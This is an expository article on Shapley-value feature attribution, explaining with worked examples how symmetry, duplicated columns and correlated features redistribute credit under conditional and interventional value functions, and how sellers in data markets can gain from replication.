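# How Shapley attributions split credit among duplicated and correlated features

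## What is a Shapley attribution, and what does symmetry require?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a group's payoff among its members. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what players can obtain by acting together. Machine learning researchers later adopted the rule to explain predictive models. The members are then the model's input features, such as the age, income and postcode on a loan application, and the payoff is the model's prediction or accuracy. Each feature's share is its attribution, or credit. The best-known family of such methods is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

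Datasets often contain duplicated or correlated features. A table may list a person's height in both centimetres and inches, or their income alongside a postcode that predicts it well. A Shapley attribution has to divide credit among these features. Symmetry, one of its defining conditions, partly determines the division by requiring equal credit for features that contribute equally. Making "contribute equally" precise takes a few definitions.

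### Players, coalitions and orders of arrival

A player is anything that receives a share of the credit, here a feature or a group of features treated as one unit. A coalition is any subset of the players, from the empty set to the full set N. The value function v assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S, for instance the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, or the accuracy achievable with those features. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is the change in value when i joins it, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

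Credit cannot simply be split by giving each player its marginal contribution to all the others, because these contributions need not add up to the total. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the example of a game in which the full set of players is worth 1 and every smaller coalition is worth 0. Removing any one player reduces the value from 1 to 0, so each of the n players has a marginal contribution of 1, and the contributions sum to n when there is only 1 to share.

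Shapley's solution is an average. Let the players arrive one at a time, with every order equally likely, and credit each with the change in value at its arrival. The mean of these credits over all orders is the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S have arrived before i. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the counting argument. There are |S|! ways to order the members of S before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to order the rest after it, so |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! possible orders have exactly the members of S before i.

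Take two features with v(A) = 4, v(B) = 2, v(AB) = 10 and an empty set worth 0. There are only two orders.

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| B, then A | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

A and B are complementary, since together they are worth 10 and their separate values add up to 6. The averaging splits the surplus of 4 equally, so A gets 4 + 2 = 6 and B gets 2 + 2 = 4. If v(AB) were 5 instead, the features would be redundant, and the averaging would split the shortfall of 1 equally, leaving 3.5 for A and 1.5 for B.

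### Four axioms, and where the equal shares come from

The Shapley value is the only attribution rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set. Symmetry requires two players to receive equal credit if they make equal marginal contributions to every coalition that contains neither of them. The null player (or dummy) axiom requires a player to receive zero credit if its marginal contribution to every coalition is zero. Additivity requires that when a game is the sum of two games, each player's credit is the sum of its credits in the two.

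In the earlier game, where all n players are necessary for a payoff of 1, a player adds 1 if everyone else has already arrived and 0 otherwise. Any two players are therefore interchangeable, so by symmetry all n credits equal the same number c. By efficiency, nc = 1, so each player receives 1/n. The argument uses nothing about the players except their number.

Sarpong and Commey recount that every value function that assigns 0 to the empty set is a weighted sum of games like this one, in which all members of some set T are necessary and the other players are irrelevant. In each game, symmetry and efficiency give the members of T equal shares, and the null player axiom gives everyone else zero. Additivity then lets us add up each player's credit across the weighted games. The example above is the sum of 4 times the game in which only A is necessary, 2 times the game in which only B is necessary,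 and 4 times the game in which both are necessary. A's credit is therefore 4 + 0 + 2 = 6.

The other axioms do not imply symmetry. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows this with the product of three features, each equal to 1 for the input being explained and almost always 0 otherwise. Shapley values give each feature a third of the credit. A rule that adds the features in one fixed order, and credits each with the resulting change in output, gives essentially everything to the last feature and nothing to the other two. This rule still satisfies efficiency, the null player axiom and additivity. The example is a response to Lundberg and Lee, who had claimed that symmetry was superfluous given the other properties they assumed. Anyone who wants to divide credit unequally among symmetric features must either drop the symmetry axiom or change the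 game.

### Two ways of leaving a feature out

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so a value function for predictions must include a rule for filling in the features outside S. We write f for the model and x for the case whose prediction we want to explain.

The conditional value function, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], averages the model's output over cases with the same values for the known features S. The value of one feature then provides information about the features correlated with it, so a feature that the model never uses can receive credit if it is correlated with one that the model does use.

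The interventional value function draws the unknown features from their overall distribution, ignoring the known ones. Only features the model uses can then receive credit, but the calculation may run the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data.

The two match when the features are statistically independent. When the features are dependent, the choice between the two is contentious and can determine whether two columns share credit at all.

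### Symmetry is a condition on the value function

A feature's Shapley credit does not depend on its column name. Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value* records Shapley's original axiom, under which the credits move with the players if one permutes the players' labels and carries the coalitions' values along. Equal treatment follows, because if swapping players i and j leaves every coalition's value unchanged, the relabelled game is identical to the original and the two players must receive equal credit.

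Researchers have disagreed about whether the form of the model's formula should matter. Sundararajan and Najmi take the symmetric model f = X1 + X2, with independent features. X1 equals 2 with probability p and 1 otherwise; X2 equals 2 with probability q and 1 otherwise. The case to explain is X1 = 2, X2 = 2. Learning that X1 is 2 raises the expected output by 2 − (1 + p) = 1 − p, whether or not X2 is already known, so X1 receives 1 − p. By the same reasoning, X2 receives 1 − q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the credits are 0.1 and 0.5, though both features have the value 2 and enter the sum in the same way.

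Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a failure of symmetry because they state the axiom for the model. If f is symmetric in two features, and the features have equal values in both the input being explained and the baseline input used for comparison, they should receive equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi accept that Shapley's axioms hold for v, but they object that the axioms have no natural interpretation there, and that someone who reads the explanation may conclude that the model uses the two features differently.

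In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) responded to an earlier version of that paper. They accept its calculations but reject its conclusion. The credits explain why this output differs from the average output, so a value farther from its mean accounts for more of the difference, and a value at its mean accounts for none. The value function is also not symmetric in this example. Knowing only X1 gives an expected output of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, while knowing only X2 gives 1.9 + 2 = 3.9. Because these two coalitions have different values, the symmetry axiom does not require equal credit. The features are independent, so the conditional and interventional value functions coincide here, and the choice between them cannot explain the unequal credits.

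The disagreement is over which object the symmetry axiom should govern, not over any theorem, and the answer depends on the comparison. With a single baseline input of (1, 1), each feature accounts for a rise of exactly 1, so the credits are equal, as Sundararajan and Najmi would want. With the dataset average as the baseline, the credits are 0.1 and 0.5 because the two features have different typical values in the data. Janzing and colleagues seem to be right about what these numbers mean, but the warning about how people may read them still applies. The credits explain why this output is above average, but they are a poor guide to whether the model treats the two features alike.

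Merrick and Taly (2019) give a starker example in *The Explanation Game*. Their toy model recommends an applicant to a moving company only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. In the example's population, 90% of applicants are male and 50% are good lifters, all of them men. For a man who lifts well, the model's output is 1, against an average of 0.5. The interventional value function equals 0.5 when only his sex is known and 0.9 when only his lifting ability is known. Being male therefore receives 0.05 and lifting receives 0.45, although the model requires both. The gap is slightly wider with the conditional value function, at 0.028 against 0.472. With a uniform distribution in place of the population's, each feature receives 0.375. Merrick and Taly trace the inequality to the features' different distributions, since the model treats both features the same way.

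The symmetry axiom also does not depend on causal relationships in the world. Janzing and colleagues use causal language only for how a program's numerical inputs determine its output, and they leave open how the underlying features influence one another. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) consider a sensitive feature and a non-sensitive one that is perfectly correlated with it. Under the conditional value function, the two receive equal credit, whatever their legal or causal status.

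### When two features are copies

Two features i and j are copies if, for every coalition S that contains neither,

v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S ∪ {i, j}).

The equality on the left is the condition for symmetry. The one on the right means that once either feature is present, adding its duplicate does not change the value. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, use an equivalent pair of conditions for data markets, where a seller might submit the same records under several identities. Under these conditions, a replica can replace the original in any coalition without changing the coalition's value, and it contributes zero to a coalition that already contains the original or another replica. Kumar and colleagues obtain the same pattern from a dataset with features A and B and a third feature C that always equals B.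 Under the conditional value function, v(B) = v(C) = v(BC) and v(AB) = v(AC) = v(ABC).

Two features can be symmetric without being copies. Suppose opening a safe is worth 1 and requires two different keys. Each key alone is worth 0, the pair is worth 1, and by symmetry each key receives 1/2. Now suppose the safe has one lock and two identical keys. Each key alone is worth 1, the pair is still worth 1, and each key again receives 1/2, even though this safe would still open if one key were lost. Complementary features and copies can therefore receive the same attributions.

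Identical columns need not be copies in the formal sense, because the definition depends on the value function v, not on the data. If a model uses B and ignores an identical column C, then C is a null player under the interventional value function. Columns that differ can also be copies, as Sundararajan and Najmi describe. Suppose an analyst estimates the conditional value function directly from the training rows, and the case to explain has a value in every column that no other row shares, which is common with continuous measurements. Any single feature then identifies the row, so every non-empty coalition is worth the full prediction. All columns are therefore copies of one another and receive equal credit, however differently the model uses them. Sundararajan and Najmi report that a tiny amount of noise in a diabetes dataset with ten features made all ten attributions identical. An analyst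 who finds equal credits should rule out this artefact before looking for duplicated information.

### One prediction or a whole dataset

All the credits so far are local, meaning each explains one prediction. Many users want a global ranking of features over a dataset. One way to get it is to define a game whose payoff is global. Older work in statistics divides the R² of a linear regression, the share of variance it explains, among its predictors. A newer method called SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) uses the reduction in a model's prediction error as the payoff.

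In practice, as *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) observes, scientists tend simply to aggregate local attributions. The usual recipe, which *$\phi$-Table* (2025) states as a formula, is the mean absolute value over m cases:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\phi_{ij}|$$

where φ_ij is the credit of feature j in case i. The absolute value is there for a reason. In the X1 + X2 example, X1 receives 1 − p when it equals 2 and −p when it equals 1, and the plain average over the population is zero for any p. The mean absolute credit is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 for X1 with p = 0.9 and 0.5 for X2 with q = 0.5. A column that seldom varies ranks low even if the model gives it the same weight as its neighbour.

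Because they use absolute values, the global scores no longer show whether a feature pushes predictions up or down. Local credits add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, but the global scores have no such total. They also measure how far a feature moves the output, which may differ from how much it improves accuracy. Two features that are symmetric in every case still get equal global scores.

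*Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), a study of fat-based particles that carry drugs, is a recent example of the practice. It ranks features by mean absolute SHAP value on held-out test data for three kinds of model, then combines the three rankings into one. The dataset had extra columns flagging missing values, and the researchers merged each flag's contributions with those of its feature. Otherwise, one molecular property could have appeared twice in the ranking, with its credit split between the two entries.

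## What happens to the credit when a feature is copied?

If a table contains the same feature twice, symmetry gives the two columns equal credit. It does not determine their combined credit, which in most games differs from what the original feature received alone. Efficiency fixes the sum over all features, so if the copies together gain credit, the other features together lose the same amount, and vice versa.

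### Adding one copy

Kumar and colleagues compare two functions for their features A, B and C, where C always equals B. The first is a model f trained on all three features. The second takes only A and B and is defined as f′(x_A, x_B) = f(x_A, x_B, x_B). Both return the same prediction for every case that can occur in the data. Under the conditional value function, every coalition of A and B also has the same value in both games, so the games differ only in whether C counts as a player.

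We measure all values relative to the empty set, so v(∅) = 0. With only A and B as players, the credits are

$$\phi'(A)=\tfrac12 v(A)+\tfrac12\,[v(AB)-v(B)],\qquad \phi'(B)=\tfrac12 v(B)+\tfrac12\,[v(AB)-v(A)]$$

With C in the game there are six orders of arrival. Whichever of B and C arrives later adds nothing.

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | v(A) | v(AB) − v(A) | 0 |
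| A, C, B | v(A) | 0 | v(AB) − v(A) |
| B, A, C | v(AB) − v(B) | v(B) | 0 |
| B, C, A | v(AB) − v(B) | v(B) | 0 |
| C, A, B | v(AB) − v(B) | 0 | v(B) |
| C, B, A | v(AB) − v(B) | 0 | v(B) |

Averaging each column gives

$$\phi(A)=\tfrac13 v(A)+\tfrac23\,[v(AB)-v(B)],\qquad \phi(B)=\phi(C)=\tfrac13 v(B)+\tfrac16\,[v(AB)-v(A)]$$

Without the copy, A comes before B in half of the orders. When C, a copy of B, is added, A comes before both in only a third of them. A's credit therefore depends less on what A is worth alone and more on what it adds to B. The combined credit of B and C depends more on what B is worth alone and less on what it adds to A, because at least one of the copies now comes before A in two thirds of the orders.

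Kumar and colleagues point out that B's two-player credit equals neither its three-player credit nor the sum of the credits of B and C. Subtracting the two-player credit from that sum gives the size of the discrepancy:

$$\phi(B)+\phi(C)-\phi'(B)=\tfrac16\,[v(A)+v(B)-v(AB)]$$

The term in brackets is the overlap between A and B. If the features are redundant, the overlap is positive, and adding one copy of B moves a sixth of it from A to B and its copy. If they are complementary, the term is negative and credit moves to A instead. The combined credit of B and its copy equals B's original credit only if the value of A and B together is the sum of their separate values.

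In the earlier example with v(A) = 4, v(B) = 2 and v(AB) = 10, A received 6 and B received 4. After we copy B, A receives 6.67 and the two copies receive 1.67 each, or 3.33 together. If v(AB) is 5 instead, the features are redundant, and A starts with 3.5 and B with 1.5. Copying B then lowers A's credit to 3.33 and raises the copies' total to 1.67, though each copy receives 0.83.

The same weights appear in a different game. *What makes you unique?* (2021) measures how much each variable helps to single out a record in a dataset. The value of a set of variables is its entropy, a measure of how finely the variables divide the records. When one of two variables has a duplicate, the duplicated variable receives a third of its own entropy plus a sixth of the entropy it has left once the other variable is known. The paper's more realistic example of duplication is a table of transactions that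 records each customer's email address and mobile phone number, which correspond almost one to one.

Kumar and colleagues see this result as a problem for anyone who uses these credits to audit a model. Suppose B is the sensitive feature and C is its perfect proxy, as in the previous section. One auditor may count both as players while another counts only B. They would then report different credits for both A and B, even though they are examining effectively the same function. Kumar and colleagues say it is not obvious which auditor has chosen the right set of players, and the Shapley axioms do not settle the question because they apply only after someone has fixed that set.

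### Any number of copies

Now let m columns carry the same information as B, counting the original. Only the first of them to arrive can add anything. It adds v(B) if it comes before A and v(AB) − v(A) if it comes after. A is equally likely to occupy any of the m + 1 places in the order, so it comes before all the copies with probability 1/(m + 1). The copies' total is therefore

$$\Phi_m(B)=\frac{m}{m+1}\,v(B)+\frac{1}{m+1}\,[v(AB)-v(A)]$$

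and A receives the rest:

$$\phi_m(A)=\frac{1}{m+1}\,v(A)+\frac{m}{m+1}\,[v(AB)-v(B)]$$

Setting m = 1 and m = 2 gives the two sets of credits above. As m grows, the copies' total tends to v(B), what B is worth alone, and A's credit tends to v(AB) − v(B), what A adds once B is known. With enough copies, some version of B almost always comes before A, so the Shapley value's averaging over orders has almost no effect. In the complementary example, the total for B and its copies falls from 4 before copying toward 2, while A's credit rises from 6 toward 8.

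Each column's credit goes to zero in every case, because more and more columns share a bounded total. This effect, called attribution dilution, would happen even if the total stayed the same. Because the total also changes, adding the copies' credits together does not generally recover what B would have received as a single column. To recover it, the analyst has to treat the copies as one player.

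The weighted sum of simple games from the previous section shows which credits can change. In the complementary example, copying B doesn't change the credit from the one-feature games. A still gets 4 from its own game, and the copies together still get 2 from theirs. The remaining game has a weight of 4, and success in it requires A and at least one copy of B. B's share of that game was 1/2 before copying, but the two copies together get only 1/3, so they receive 1.33 of the 4 and A receives 2.67.

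Another feature, D, that never appears in the same simple game as B keeps exactly the credit it had. Copying a feature therefore redistributes credit only among features that overlap with it or complement it, though in a real dataset that may be most features.

### Three cases that start from equal credit

Copying a feature can affect the credit split in different ways, as three small games show. In each game, A and B start with a credit of 1/2 each, and we then add one copy of B.

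| Game | Values of A, B and AB | A after copying | Each copy of B | Copies' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Either feature suffices | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Both features are necessary | 0, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

In the additive game, the intuitive answer is correct. B's credit divides in half and A does not notice any change in its own.

In the game where either feature suffices, A and B are already copies of each other, so a copy of B is a third interchangeable column. Each column receives 1/3, so B and its copy together receive 2/3 of the credit, up from 1/2 for B alone. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the two-player version of this game, with two AI models that have identical outputs, to argue that a positive Shapley value does not show that a player is needed. Each model receives 1/2, although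 either one could be removed without loss. With ten identical players, each still receives 1/10, even though no single player is needed.

When both features are necessary, duplicating B once lowers B's total credit from 1/2 to 1/3. With m copies of B, counting the original, A receives m/(m + 1) and each copy receives 1/[m(m + 1)], so A's credit is m² times that of any one copy. This ratio is 4 with two copies and 100 with ten, even though the prediction depends on B's information exactly as much as on A's.

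The larger credit to A in this last game makes some sense, because losing A would destroy all the value, while losing one copy of B would leave it unchanged. But the credits are a poor measure of how much the information in B matters, since that doesn't depend on how many times the table records it. The original credits also don't show what effect copying will have, because they are 1/2 and 1/2 in all three games.

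### A copied feature that drops from first place to last

*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which copying reverses a ranking. Three features, f1, f2 and f3, are independent fair coin flips, and the target is y = f1 AND (f2 OR f3). A coalition's value is its mutual information with y, which is how much knowing its features reduces uncertainty about y. We can check the example by computing every coalition's value in bits.

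| Coalition | Value |
|---|---|
| f1 | 0.549 |
| f2 (the same for f3) | 0.049 |
| f1 and f2 (the same for f1 and f3) | 0.704 |
| f2 and f3 | 0.204 |
| f1, f2 and f3 | 0.954 |

For instance, y is true in three of the eight equally likely combinations, which gives it an entropy of 0.954 bits. If f1 is false, y is certainly false, which leaves 0 bits. If f1 is true, y is true with probability 3/4, which leaves 0.811 bits. The average of the two is 0.406 bits, so f1 alone is worth 0.954 − 0.406 = 0.549 bits, allowing for rounding.

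The Shapley values of this game are 0.65 for f1 and 0.15 each for f2 and f3, matching the figures Catav and colleagues report. They state that if f1 is "duplicated 3 times", the credits become 0.15 for each copy of f1 and 0.18 each for f2 and f3. By efficiency, the credits must still add up to 0.954, since copies add no new information about y. Subtracting the 0.36 for f2 and f3 leaves about 0.59, or roughly four columns at 0.15 each. "Duplicated 3 times" must therefore mean three extra columns, or four in all.

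With four copies of f1, the reasoning is the same as before, except that there are two other features instead of one. Only the first copy to arrive can add anything, and the amount depends on how many of f2 and f3 arrived before it. The probabilities are 2/3 for neither, 4/15 for exactly one and 1/15 for both. The contributions in those cases are 0.549, 0.704 − 0.049 = 0.656 and 0.954 − 0.204 = 0.750, again allowing for rounding. The weighted average is 0.591. Repeating the calculation with fewer copies shows how the ranking changes.

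| Columns carrying f1 | Each copy of f1 | Copies' total | f2 and f3, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.151 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.618 | 0.168 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.601 | 0.177 |
| 4 | 0.148 | 0.591 | 0.182 |

Most of the fall from 0.651 to 0.148 comes from splitting f1's credit among four copies. The split alone would not have reversed the ranking, because four equal shares of 0.651 would be 0.163 each, still more than the 0.151 that f2 and f3 each started with. The ranking reversed because the copies also lost a combined 0.061 to f2 and f3. This happens because f1 is complementary to f2 and f3 under this measure, meaning that it contributes more when more of them are already known.

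Catav and colleagues consider scientists who use importance scores to learn about the world rather than about one model. They imagine a researcher who suspects that a biological mechanism causes a disease and so measures many proteins that the mechanism controls. The levels of these proteins rise and fall together, so each new measurement lowers the credit of the others, and the relevant proteins look less important even though her suspicion was correct. The score that Catav and colleagues propose is based on each feature's largest marginal contribution and does not change when someone duplicates a feature.

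The example is extreme, with perfect copies and a target that follows a logical rule without noise. It still shows that the ranking of the columns depends partly on how many times someone chose to measure each thing, and that choice may have nothing to do with the disease.

### When copying pays

In a market for data, the total credit across copies matters more than the credit per column, because a seller who submits several copies is paid for all of them. In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019) design a market in which sellers offer features and buyers pay for better predictions. In their running example, shops sell minute-by-minute foot-traffic counts to a logistics company that wants to forecast demand. The sellers divide the revenue in proportion to their Shapley values, with prediction accuracy as the payoff.

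Suppose two sellers offer identical features and the buyer needs only one of them. Shapley attribution gives each seller 1/2 of the revenue. If one seller submits her feature a second time under another name, her share rises to 2/3 and her competitor's falls to 1/3, even though the buyer's predictions do not improve. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the usual Shapley axioms are not enough for goods that cost nothing to reproduce, and they add a requirement of robustness to replication. Under this requirement, a seller's original and copies together may receive at most what the original received before it was copied, plus a small tolerance.

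Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, trace the incentive to copy features to the conditional value function, which can credit a duplicate even if the model ignores it.

Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, tested replication on images of handwritten digits. The players are parties that contribute training examples, so a copy is a duplicated dataset. An honest party holds images of 0 and 8. A second party holds images of 2 and 8 and creates up to four replicas of itself. All of them pool their data to train a logistic regression classifier to tell apart 0, 2 and 8. With accuracy as the value function, the replicating party's combined Shapley value rises with each replica, and the honest party's falls.

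To get a rough sense of the size of the effect, suppose the three digits are equally common and each party's data allow perfect recognition of its own two digits and none of the third. Each party is then worth 2/3 alone and the two are worth 1 together, so they overlap by 1/3, the value of the shared 8s. By the formula above, the honest party's credit falls from 1/2 to 0.39 when it faces five copies of its competitor's data.

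The formula assumes that a duplicate has no effect on a coalition that already contains the original. This is less obvious for training examples than for known feature values, because repeated examples get more weight in training. Ohrimenko and colleagues tested the assumption with ten parties, each holding 1,000 images of one digit, and let one party replicate its images up to 50 times. Replicating the 0s improved recognition of 0s at first, but the improvement then levelled off. Replicating the 4s made recognition of 0s slightly worse. Overall accuracy fell only a little for both logistic regression and a small neural network, so the assumption held approximately.

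### The general result and its conditions

Han and colleagues prove that the gain from copying extends to a large class of games. Their theorem applies when the replicas are copies in the sense defined earlier and the game is submodular. Submodular games have diminishing returns, meaning that a player's marginal contribution to a coalition is at least as large as it would be to any larger coalition that includes all the same members.

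Under these conditions, a player's total Shapley value in a submodular game never falls as it adds replicas, and it converges to v({i}), the player's value alone. The first copy brings the largest gain, and later gains shrink, though the gain can be zero, as the additive game shows. Han and colleagues describe the Shapley value as not replication-robust because a player can gain by replicating.

For a single copy, their proof rests on an explicit formula for the change in player i's total. With n players before copying,

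$$\delta\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{(n+1)!}\,(n-2|S|-1)\,[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)]$$

The factor n − 2|S| − 1 is positive for coalitions with fewer than half of the other players and negative for those with more than half. Han and colleagues pair each small coalition with a larger one that contains it and has the opposite weight. Under diminishing returns, i contributes at least as much to the smaller coalition as to the larger one, so the weighted contributions in each pair add up to zero or more.

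In their worked example, a player contributes 3 to the empty coalition, 2 on average to a coalition of one other player, and 1 to a coalition of both. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 2. Adding one replica changes the weights from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which raises the combined value of the player and its replica to 7/3. More replicas would bring that total closer to 3.

When returns increase, the same pairing gives pairs that each add up to zero or less, so a copy can only lower the player's total or leave it unchanged. Returns increase in Catav and colleagues' game and in the game where both features are necessary. Whether copying raises the player's total therefore depends on whether the players are mostly redundant or mostly complementary.

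When parties pool training data, the evidence suggests that their contributions tend to be redundant. Han and colleagues trained neural networks to predict forest types from terrain measurements and to classify photographs from two standard collections. The parties' average contributions fell as coalitions grew, and in every setting the replicating party's share of the total payoff rose with the number of replicas. Ohrimenko and colleagues do assume increasing returns to prove results about their own payment rule, but they present this assumption as sufficient for the proof, not necessary. Features are harder to generalise about. Two blood markers of one condition may be largely redundant, while a doctor may learn little from a dose or a body weight unless she knows both.

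A seller whose data are complementary to everyone else's can still profit from false names. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) start from a game in which A and B are both necessary and each receives 1/2. If A submits a second copy of her whole dataset, her total falls to 1/3. If she instead splits the dataset into two parts that the buyer needs together, there are three necessary players who receive 1/3 each, so A collects 2/3.

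Burnat and Davidson use this example to prove that no payment rule can both pay exact Shapley values to the submitted identities and guarantee that nobody gains by submitting under several names. The result holds even when adding players never lowers a coalition's value and every coalition is worth either 0 or 1. In their simulations of duplicate and near-duplicate attacks on synthetic classification tasks, attackers paid according to the ordinary Shapley value received 1.74 times what they would have received by submitting honestly.

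A seller could add a little noise to each copy to avoid detection. Han and colleagues consider noisy copies that contribute as much as the original to coalitions of the other players, but at most a small amount ε to coalitions that already contain another noisy copy. With k extra copies, the seller's total credit is at most (k + 1)ε higher than it would be with exact copies.

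## Do correlated features always share credit?

Correlated features share credit under the conditional value function but, in general, not under the interventional one. With the conditional value function, two columns that always match receive equal credit, even if the model ignores one of them, so the formula for m copies holds for duplicated columns. With the interventional value function, each column's credit depends on how the model uses it. A column the model ignores receives no credit, and adding an ignored duplicate leaves every other credit unchanged.

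### Two correlated features in a linear model

Take a linear model f = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ with two jointly normal features. Both are standardised, so each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is r. The average prediction is then 0. If we know only that X₁ = x₁, our best estimate of X₂ is rx₁, and vice versa. The conditional value function is therefore

$$v(1)=b_1x_1+b_2rx_1,\qquad v(2)=b_2x_2+b_1rx_2,\qquad v(12)=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$$

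X₁ adds v(1) if it arrives first and v(12) − v(2) = b₁x₁ − b₁rx₂ if it arrives second. Its credit is the average of the two:

$$\phi_1=b_1x_1+\frac r2\,(b_2x_1-b_1x_2)$$

The first term is the interventional credit. Chen, Janizek and colleagues write it as b(x − mean) for features on any scale in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. The second term is the credit that correlation moves between the features. It appears in X₂'s credit with the opposite sign, so the total stays the same. In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for any number of jointly normal features, provided none is an exact linear combination of the others. In this version, each feature's conditional credit is a weighted sum of all the features' deviations from their means.

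Suppose the model uses only X₁, with b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, and the case to explain has x₁ = x₂ = 1.

| Correlation r | Conditional credit to X₁ (1 − r/2) | Conditional credit to X₂ (r/2) | Interventional credit to X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

The conditional credits approach an equal split gradually, with no threshold at which two columns start to count as duplicates. This also happens when the model uses both features. Chen and colleagues simulate the model f = X₁ + 2X₂ + 3X₃ with every feature equal to 1. If the features are independent, the credits are 1, 2 and 3. If X₂ and X₃ have correlation r, the formula gives them 2 + r/2 and 3 − r/2, which both approach 2.5 as r approaches 1.

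For a single prediction, correlation doesn't always move credit towards an equal split. If the model uses only X₁ and r = 0.9, but x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, then X₁ receives 1.45 and X₂ receives −0.45. A low value of X₂ would normally suggest a low prediction, so X₂ receives negative credit even though this prediction is high. Across the population, the mean absolute credits are about 0.50 for X₁ and 0.36 for X₂. A global ranking would therefore place the unused column above many columns that the model uses.

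The correlation coefficient alone doesn't determine the split when the features are not normal. Merrick and Taly's hiring example includes a second model, which recommends every man and ignores lifting ability. For a man who lifts well, the output is 1, against an average of 0.9. Knowing that he is male raises the expected output to 1, and so does knowing that he lifts well, because all the good lifters in this population are men. Merrick and Taly report that the conditional value function gives each feature 0.05, while the interventional one gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting. The conditional split is equal even though the correlation between the two features, calculated from the population's frequencies, is only 1/3.

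### Exact copies with unequal weights

The two value functions can also disagree when the model uses both columns. Suppose X₁ has mean 0, X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, and the model is f = bX₁ + (1 − b)X₂. The prediction equals X₁ for every row that can occur, whatever b is. For a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the credits are as follows.

| Weight b | Model | Interventional credit to X₁ and X₂ | Conditional credit to X₁ and X₂ |
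|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X₁ | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 0.7 | 0.7X₁ + 0.3X₂ | 0.7 and 0.3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 3 | 3X₁ − 2X₂ | 3 and −2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Either column alone is enough to predict an output of 1, so the conditional value function always splits the credit equally. The interventional value function holds one column at 1 and lets the other vary around 0, so each column's credit is its weight. In the last row, X₂ appears to lower the prediction considerably, even though all four models make the same predictions on all real data.

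*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) generalises this point. The data manifold is the region where real data lie, and when features are dependent it covers only part of the space of possible inputs. In our example, it is the line X₁ − X₂ = 0. Adding any multiple of X₁ − X₂ to the model changes its formula without changing any prediction on real data. All such models have the same conditional credits but different interventional credits.

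The dispute is mainly about whether an explanation should depend on b. If the two columns could differ, for instance because one of two sensors fails, b determines what the model will output when they do. Otherwise, b only reflects how the model happened to be fitted.

### Should a feature the model ignores get credit?

Janzing and colleagues argue that a feature the model ignores should not get credit just because it is correlated with one the model uses. Their example is the model f = X₁ with two binary features, X₁ and X₂, that are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the prediction is 1/2 above average. The conditional value function gives 1/4 to each feature, whereas the interventional one gives the full 1/2 to X₁.

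The model f doesn't depend on X₂, but giving X₂ credit is consistent with the null player axiom, which, like symmetry, applies to v rather than to f. Knowing X₂ alone raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, so X₂ isn't a null player in v. Janzing and colleagues object that users care whether f depends on X₂.

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional value function by considering what it means to drop a feature. A program's inputs cause its output, so we can ask what the program would output if someone set X₁ to a chosen value inside it. Setting X₁ would not change the other inputs, so they should keep their usual joint distribution. Averaging the output over that distribution gives the interventional value function. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function and used the interventional one as an approximation because it is easier to compute. Janzing and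 colleagues consider the approximation to be the right quantity and warn against trying to "improve" it.

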